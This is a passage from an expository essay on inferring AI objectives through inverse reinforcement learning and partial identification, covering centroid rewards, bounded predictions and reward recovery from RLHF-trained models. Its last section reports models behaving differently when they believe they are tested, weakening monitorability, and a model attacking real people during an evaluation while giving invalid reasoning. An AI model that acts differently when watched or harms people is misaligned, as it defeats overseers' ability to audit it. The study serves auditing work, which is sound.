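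The average rule is easy to apply. Because the value of a policy is linear in the reward, the policy with the smallest average loss is the best policy for the average reward, or centroid. But the average depends on how one weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any data. They instead choose a set of rewards with limits on the values of states and on the shortfalls of actions, so that all policies are equally likely at the start.

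With these weights, the centroid has a simple formula. For an exactly optimal agent that always takes the same action in a given state, it is 1 for the action the agent takes and 0 for the others, in every state the agent visits. For an agent that chooses by softmax, it is $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, up to scale. Estimating the centroid does not require knowing the transitions. If an exactly optimal agent visits ten states, each in at least 1% of trajectories, about 530 trajectories are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95% probability. In the original environment, the best policy for the centroid is also optimal for the true reward.

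There is no such guarantee for a new environment, and the formula suggests a reason. The softmax centroid is the reward obtained earlier by setting the unknown value function to zero, so averaging has removed everything the agent might have wanted from future states. The remaining reward is for repeating the agent's actions, whatever they now lead to. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations on a grid, where the new environment reversed the directions of the arrows, the resulting policies mostly replayed the original agent's actions.

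In the two-state world, the centroid for an optimal agent is 1 for moving from L and 1 for staying in R. After the swap, an agent with this reward keeps choosing "move" at L and never reaches R. If the true reward was for being in R, it collects nothing when it could have collected 9. The worst-case rule does better here because it sends the agent to R. With rewards between −1 and 1, going to R and staying there can lose at most about 11.5 in total, while remaining in L can lose up to 19.8. The centroid is a reasonable choice if the actions are likely to have the same effects in the new setting, but a change in those effects is often the reason for inferring a reward.

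The economists Canen and Song (2021), in *Counterfactual Analysis Under Partial Identification Using Locally Robust Refinement*, propose another way to choose within an identified set, which is to keep the parameter values whose predictions change least when the selection rule changes slightly. In entry games, these are the values that make multiple equilibria as rare as possible. In the earlier game where both firms enter 25% of markets, the rule would pick $\theta = 0.5$ from the interval between 0.5 and 1. Assuming that the firms always enter when both can gives the same value. Canen and Song acknowledge that the data support all the values in the set equally well, so a prediction's stability is not evidence that it is correct.

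### Bounding a prediction directly

When a model allows several outcomes, predictions about new conditions are uncertain because both the parameters and the rule that selects among the outcomes are uncertain. Kline and Tamer handle this in two steps. The researcher first estimates the identified set, using any existing method. Then, for each parameter value in the set, they compute all the outcomes the model allows under the new conditions, and combine the results. The same estimates can be reused for many predictions. In an application to airlines' decisions to enter markets, all the computations took less than an hour on an ordinary computer.

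Li (2026), in *Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions*, merges the two steps by treating the prediction as one more unknown parameter and adding the conditions that link it to the original model. A value of the prediction is possible if some combination of the other unknowns satisfies all the conditions. The researcher does not have to compute the identified set for the original parameters first, or simulate a model that allows several outcomes.

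Li uses two kinds of conditions. Support restrictions must hold in every case, for example that the agent takes one of its two best actions. Moment restrictions must hold on average, for example that the mean drawback of the shortcut is 0.5. They let the researcher leave the full distribution of the latent variable unspecified, whereas the core test requires specifying it. Li warns against rewriting a support restriction as an average, because this can make the bounds much wider.

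The earlier predictions for stricter reviews, which make every shortcut worth 0.1 less, took $\theta=0.5$ as known. The merged approach can drop that assumption, in what is again a new calculation. Suppose the agent still overlooks the fix in exactly the same tasks. The unknowns are $\theta$ and the share of all tasks in which the agent overlooks the fix within each of three groups:

- $a$, where the shortcut is better than asking both before and after the change;
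- $b$, where it is better only before;
- $c$, where it is never better.

The record requires $a+b=0.3$ and $c=0.1$. Since $u$ is uniform, the groups make up $\theta-0.1$, 0.1 and $1-\theta$ of all tasks, so

$$a\le\theta-0.1,\qquad b\le 0.1,\qquad c\le 1-\theta.$$

The new share of shortcuts is $a$, which must be at least 0.2 because $b$ is at most 0.1, and cannot exceed 0.3. Each limit is possible for some $\theta$. The developer can therefore predict between 20% and 30% shortcuts while knowing only that $\theta$ lies between 0.3 and 0.9. The range is this narrow because the change affects how the shortcut ranks against asking in only 10% of tasks, whatever $\theta$ is.

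Most of the precision comes from the assumption about the agent's oversights. If the agent may overlook the fix in different tasks after the change, the same calculation gives a range from 0% to 80%.

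## Inferring the objectives of language models

Researchers have recently begun to apply IRL to language models. They typically train a small model with a known reward and then try to recover that reward from the model's outputs. In most of these studies, the reward comes from a classifier that scores how toxic a text is, so training makes the model less abusive. The studies use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with the classifier in place of human judges.

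### What a pair of outputs reveals

The data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from the model before RLHF and one from the model after it. RLHF commonly maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. If training reaches the optimum, the original policy $\pi_0$ and the trained policy $\pi_E$ satisfy

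$$R(p,o)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_E(o\mid p)}{\pi_0(o\mid p)}+c(p)$$

for every prompt $p$ and output $o$. This is the softmax formula for a task with one step, except that it measures probabilities relative to the original model. The unknown $c(p)$ is again one free number per state.

Suppose an observer has both responses but doesn't know which model wrote which. The probability that the trained model wrote the first is $1/(1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)/\beta})$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the responses' rewards. The term $c(p)$ cancels out. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this result with one response from the trained model and several from the original. A network that learns to pick out the trained model's response also learns the reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

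This reward describes how RLHF changed the agent's behaviour. Suppose the coding agent fixed the bug in 30% of tasks before RLHF, took the shortcut in 60% and asked in 10%, and that after RLHF these rates were 60%, 30% and 10%. Relative to asking, the inferred reward is then $0.69\beta$ for a fix and $-0.69\beta$ for a shortcut. This ranks asking above the shortcut, although the agent still takes the shortcut three times as often as it asks. A softmax choice model applied to the final rates alone would rank the shortcut above asking.

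### Similar accuracy, different rewards

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text. Their maximum-margin method looks for a reward that scores the trained model's response well above the original model's, with a heavier penalty for pairs in which the original's response scores higher. The reward is a weighted sum of the model's internal features. The best inferred rewards classified sentences as toxic or harmless with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

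Such accuracy does not single out one reward. For the smaller model, the method produced a different reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Joselowitz and colleagues show eight that classified about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly favoured harmless text. They see this variety as a strength, because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task. But someone trying to infer the model's objective still faces the usual problem that different rewards fit the same behaviour, and eight rewards from one run don't show the full range of those that fit.

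In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the ambiguity by concentrating on pairs of responses that the current reward puts in the wrong order or scores almost equally. They prove that this shrinks the feasible reward set. But the proof works by requiring a larger margin between the two scores in these pairs, and the researcher chooses that margin. The set therefore shrinks without any new observation, and it excludes the true reward if that reward scores the two responses almost equally.

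Their experiments also show that a reconstructed reward can classify better than another yet be further from the true reward. Patel and colleagues measured this distance from 0 to 2, ignoring differences in scale and additive constants. The method that classified best had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.80, but its reward was 0.82 away from the true one. Two standard methods had F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.76 and distances of 0.69 and 0.71. The paper's text describes the best classifier as the closest to the true reward, but its table of results contradicts this. Two versions that used ground-truth toxicity labels to find errors came closer, at 0.63 and 0.67, but an auditor who doesn't know what a model pursues would not have such labels.

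Beigi and colleagues used a larger model, Llama-2-7B, and represented the reward with a neural network. They tested their method on five known reward models. The rank correlation between the inferred and the known reward ranged from 0.81 to 0.89.

### Retraining on the inferred reward

Researchers also check an inferred reward by using it to retrain the original model. In Joselowitz and colleagues' study, RLHF with the known reward reduced the smaller model's toxic outputs from 12.4% to 6.7%, and RLHF with the inferred reward reduced them to 6.2%. The larger model started at 23.7% and ended at 22.2% with the known reward and 22.3% with the inferred one. This second match is weak evidence because the model hardly changed under either reward. Patel and colleagues reached about 6% with their method, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward.

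Beigi and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their retrained models with the models that had produced the data. The retrained models won 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean that GPT-4 chose each equally often. But a method that imitates the trained model's preferences without inferring a separate reward did slightly better. Matching behaviour therefore doesn't require the right reward, as Abbeel and Ng showed for other tasks in 2004.

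Beigi and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and say they need only a reward that explains the change in behaviour and shows which features drive it, not the exact training reward. By penalising features linked to excessive caution, they reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. They needed roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples to find such features, so the method depends on already knowing what the bad behaviour looks like.

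A developer with access to the training process can instead use the method in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026), which breaks a training reward into a weighted combination of objectives described in plain language, such as conciseness. A language model proposes objectives by comparing responses from successive stages of training, and the method keeps those that best explain the remaining reward. For popular open-source reward models, the combination captured over 90% of the reward's behaviour. The method needs the reward scores themselves, so it isn't IRL.

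### A distribution over rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They treat each response as one action, with reward $\theta^\top\phi(o)$, where $\phi(o)$ contains fixed features of the text and $\theta$ their unknown weights. The prior is a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. For each pair, let $\Delta\phi$ be the features of the trained model's response minus those of the original model's response. The posterior is then

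$$p(\theta\mid\text{data})\ \propto\ p(\theta)\prod_i\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,\theta^\top\Delta\phi_i}}.$$

The number $\alpha$ is a fixed choice and plays the role of $1/\beta$. Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measure the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which falls as the distribution covers less volume. For a one-billion-parameter model, the log-determinant was −196 with one round and −897 with five. Accuracy on pairs was about the same, at 76% with one round and 75% with five.

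The drop of 701 looks large because a log-determinant sums contributions from every feature. If the features are the model's 2,048 internal dimensions, the typical standard deviation of a weight shrank by only about 16%. Splitting the pairs into rounds also adds no information, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the pairs arrive together or in five batches. Any extra contraction must therefore come from additional data or from the approximation.

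The approximation can exaggerate the contraction because it treats the weights as independent. Suppose two features, insults and swear words, always differ by the same amount between the two members of a pair. The pairs then determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. In a simple version with Gaussian noise and unit variances, the exact posterior still gives the difference a standard deviation of 1.41 after 99 observations, the same as the prior. The independent approximation gives 0.14, so an auditor using it would wrongly think the data had determined the difference.

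Even an exact posterior contracts only within the assumed statistical model. If the features can't express the language model's objective, or if training stopped far from the optimum, the posterior may concentrate on a reward that is only the best available fit. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that linear rewards over fixed features are restrictive.

They also retrained the model on the average reward from each round. With the first round's reward, it learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". From the second round on, its text was coherent and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. The later rounds therefore made the reward better for training, though other rewards may also fit. The first round's reward may have failed because incoherent text was rare in the pairs, so they hardly constrained the reward for such text.

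The posterior can also help detect unfamiliar text. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance of the reward separated affected outputs from clean ones much better than a toxicity score did. Across outputs, this variance had a correlation of 0.989 with distance from the training data. A high correlation is expected, though, because the variance in this linear model is a weighted sum of squared features, which grows with distance almost regardless of what the data contain.

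### Posterior or identified set

More data narrows a posterior over $\theta$ only in directions that affect the likelihood. If two values of $\theta$ give the same $\theta^\top\Delta\phi$ for every possible pair, they have the same likelihood, and the prior alone determines their relative probability.

The hidden-menu model of the coding agent shows the effect. Let $a$ be the probability that the agent overlooks the fix when the shortcut ranks second, and $b$ the probability when asking ranks second. The record gives two equations, $a\theta=0.3$ and $b(1-\theta)=0.1$, for three unknowns. Suppose a Bayesian developer has independent, uniform priors for $a$ and $b$. With unlimited data, the posterior density of $\theta$ is proportional to its prior density divided by $\theta(1-\theta)$, on the interval from 0.3 to 0.9. On average, the shortcut is better than asking when $\theta$ exceeds 0.5.

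| Prior density of $\theta$ | Probability that $\theta>0.5$ | Expected value of the shortcut (asking = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| $2\theta$ | 83% | 0.19 |
| Uniform | 72% | 0.14 |
| $3(1-\theta)^2$ | 38% | −0.02 |

All three posteriors rule out the same values as the core test, but they differ inside the interval, and more tasks of the same kind will not make them converge. With the uniform prior, the central 95% of the posterior runs from 0.32 to 0.89 even with unlimited data, so it excludes some values that fit the observed behaviour perfectly.

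A Bayesian can reply that the developer can't decide what to do from the interval from 0.3 to 0.9 alone. If the developer must choose between an agent that always takes the shortcut and one that always asks, the first two priors favour the shortcut and the third favours asking. An identified set does not rank its members, and averaging over it requires weights, which amount to a prior. A prior can also include knowledge, for example from similar models whose rewards are known.

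The developer can combine the two approaches by reporting the set, then the probabilities under a few defensible priors. If all the priors lead to the same action, their differences don't affect the decision. If they lead to different actions, as in the table, the developer knows that the recommendation comes from the prior and not from the record.

### What a core test would need

None of these studies computes an identified set, and their data would not be enough for a core test. Bou and colleagues, for example, generated one response per prompt from each model. A core test compares frequencies within a state, so the developer would have to sample the same prompt many times. If an action never appears in 200 samples, its probability is at most about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

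The developer would also need to sort responses into groups, which for detoxification might be toxic, harmless, evasive and incoherent. The incoherent group matters because a reward that separates only toxic from harmless text does nothing to prevent the fragments that the retrained model produced.

The hardest part is defending a prediction set. A language model writes its response piece by piece and doesn't compare all possible responses, so exact optimality over all texts is implausible. The hidden-menu model is more realistic, but the developer has to justify the smallest menu size. Asking the model to list its options before it acts could provide some evidence, although the request may add options that the model would have overlooked. The developer could instead allow a tolerance for near-optimal groups, but can't infer its size from the record.

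The developer could test such assumptions on models with known training rewards, as the IRL studies do. If the core test rejected the known reward, the prediction set would be suspect. This check would not be conclusive, because a model may not have adopted its training reward as its objective.

### Beliefs about being tested

A state also has to include what the model believes about its situation, because the same action can reveal different objectives under different beliefs. Deleting a database the model believes is simulated is a different choice from deleting one it believes is real. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that frontier models have become better at recognising tests as they have become more capable.

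A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. cheema uses the term evaluation invariance for the extent to which behaviour stays the same whether or not the model believes it is being tested. If invariance holds, the developer can leave that belief out of the state. But cheema cites a figure from Anthropic, the developer of Claude Mythos 5.2, that casts doubt on invariance. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked a concrete choice to the model treating the situation as a test. cheema points out that Anthropic says little about the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

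How much we can infer from the coding agent's record can depend on how many of its tasks it believes are real. Suppose all the tasks are tests, and the agent takes the shortcut in 30% of them. If it believes 80% of the tasks are real, its rate of shortcuts in those tasks must be between 12.5% and 37.5%. If it believes only 4% are real, the rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so we would learn almost nothing from the record about how the agent behaves when it thinks its actions have real consequences.

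A developer could try to read the belief from the model's written reasoning and run the core test separately for each belief. Monitors commonly rely on such reasoning too, but the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-deployment tests indicate a weakening of several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity evaluation. In replications, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A developer who sorted the runs by the model's stated reasoning could therefore assign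 many of them to the wrong belief.

The developer could vary the signs that the model is being tested in otherwise identical tasks and compare how often it takes each action. A difference would show that the signs matter and that the record mixes behaviour from at least two belief states. No difference would be harder to interpret, because the model may behave the same whether or not it believes it is being tested, or the changed signs may not have altered what it believed.
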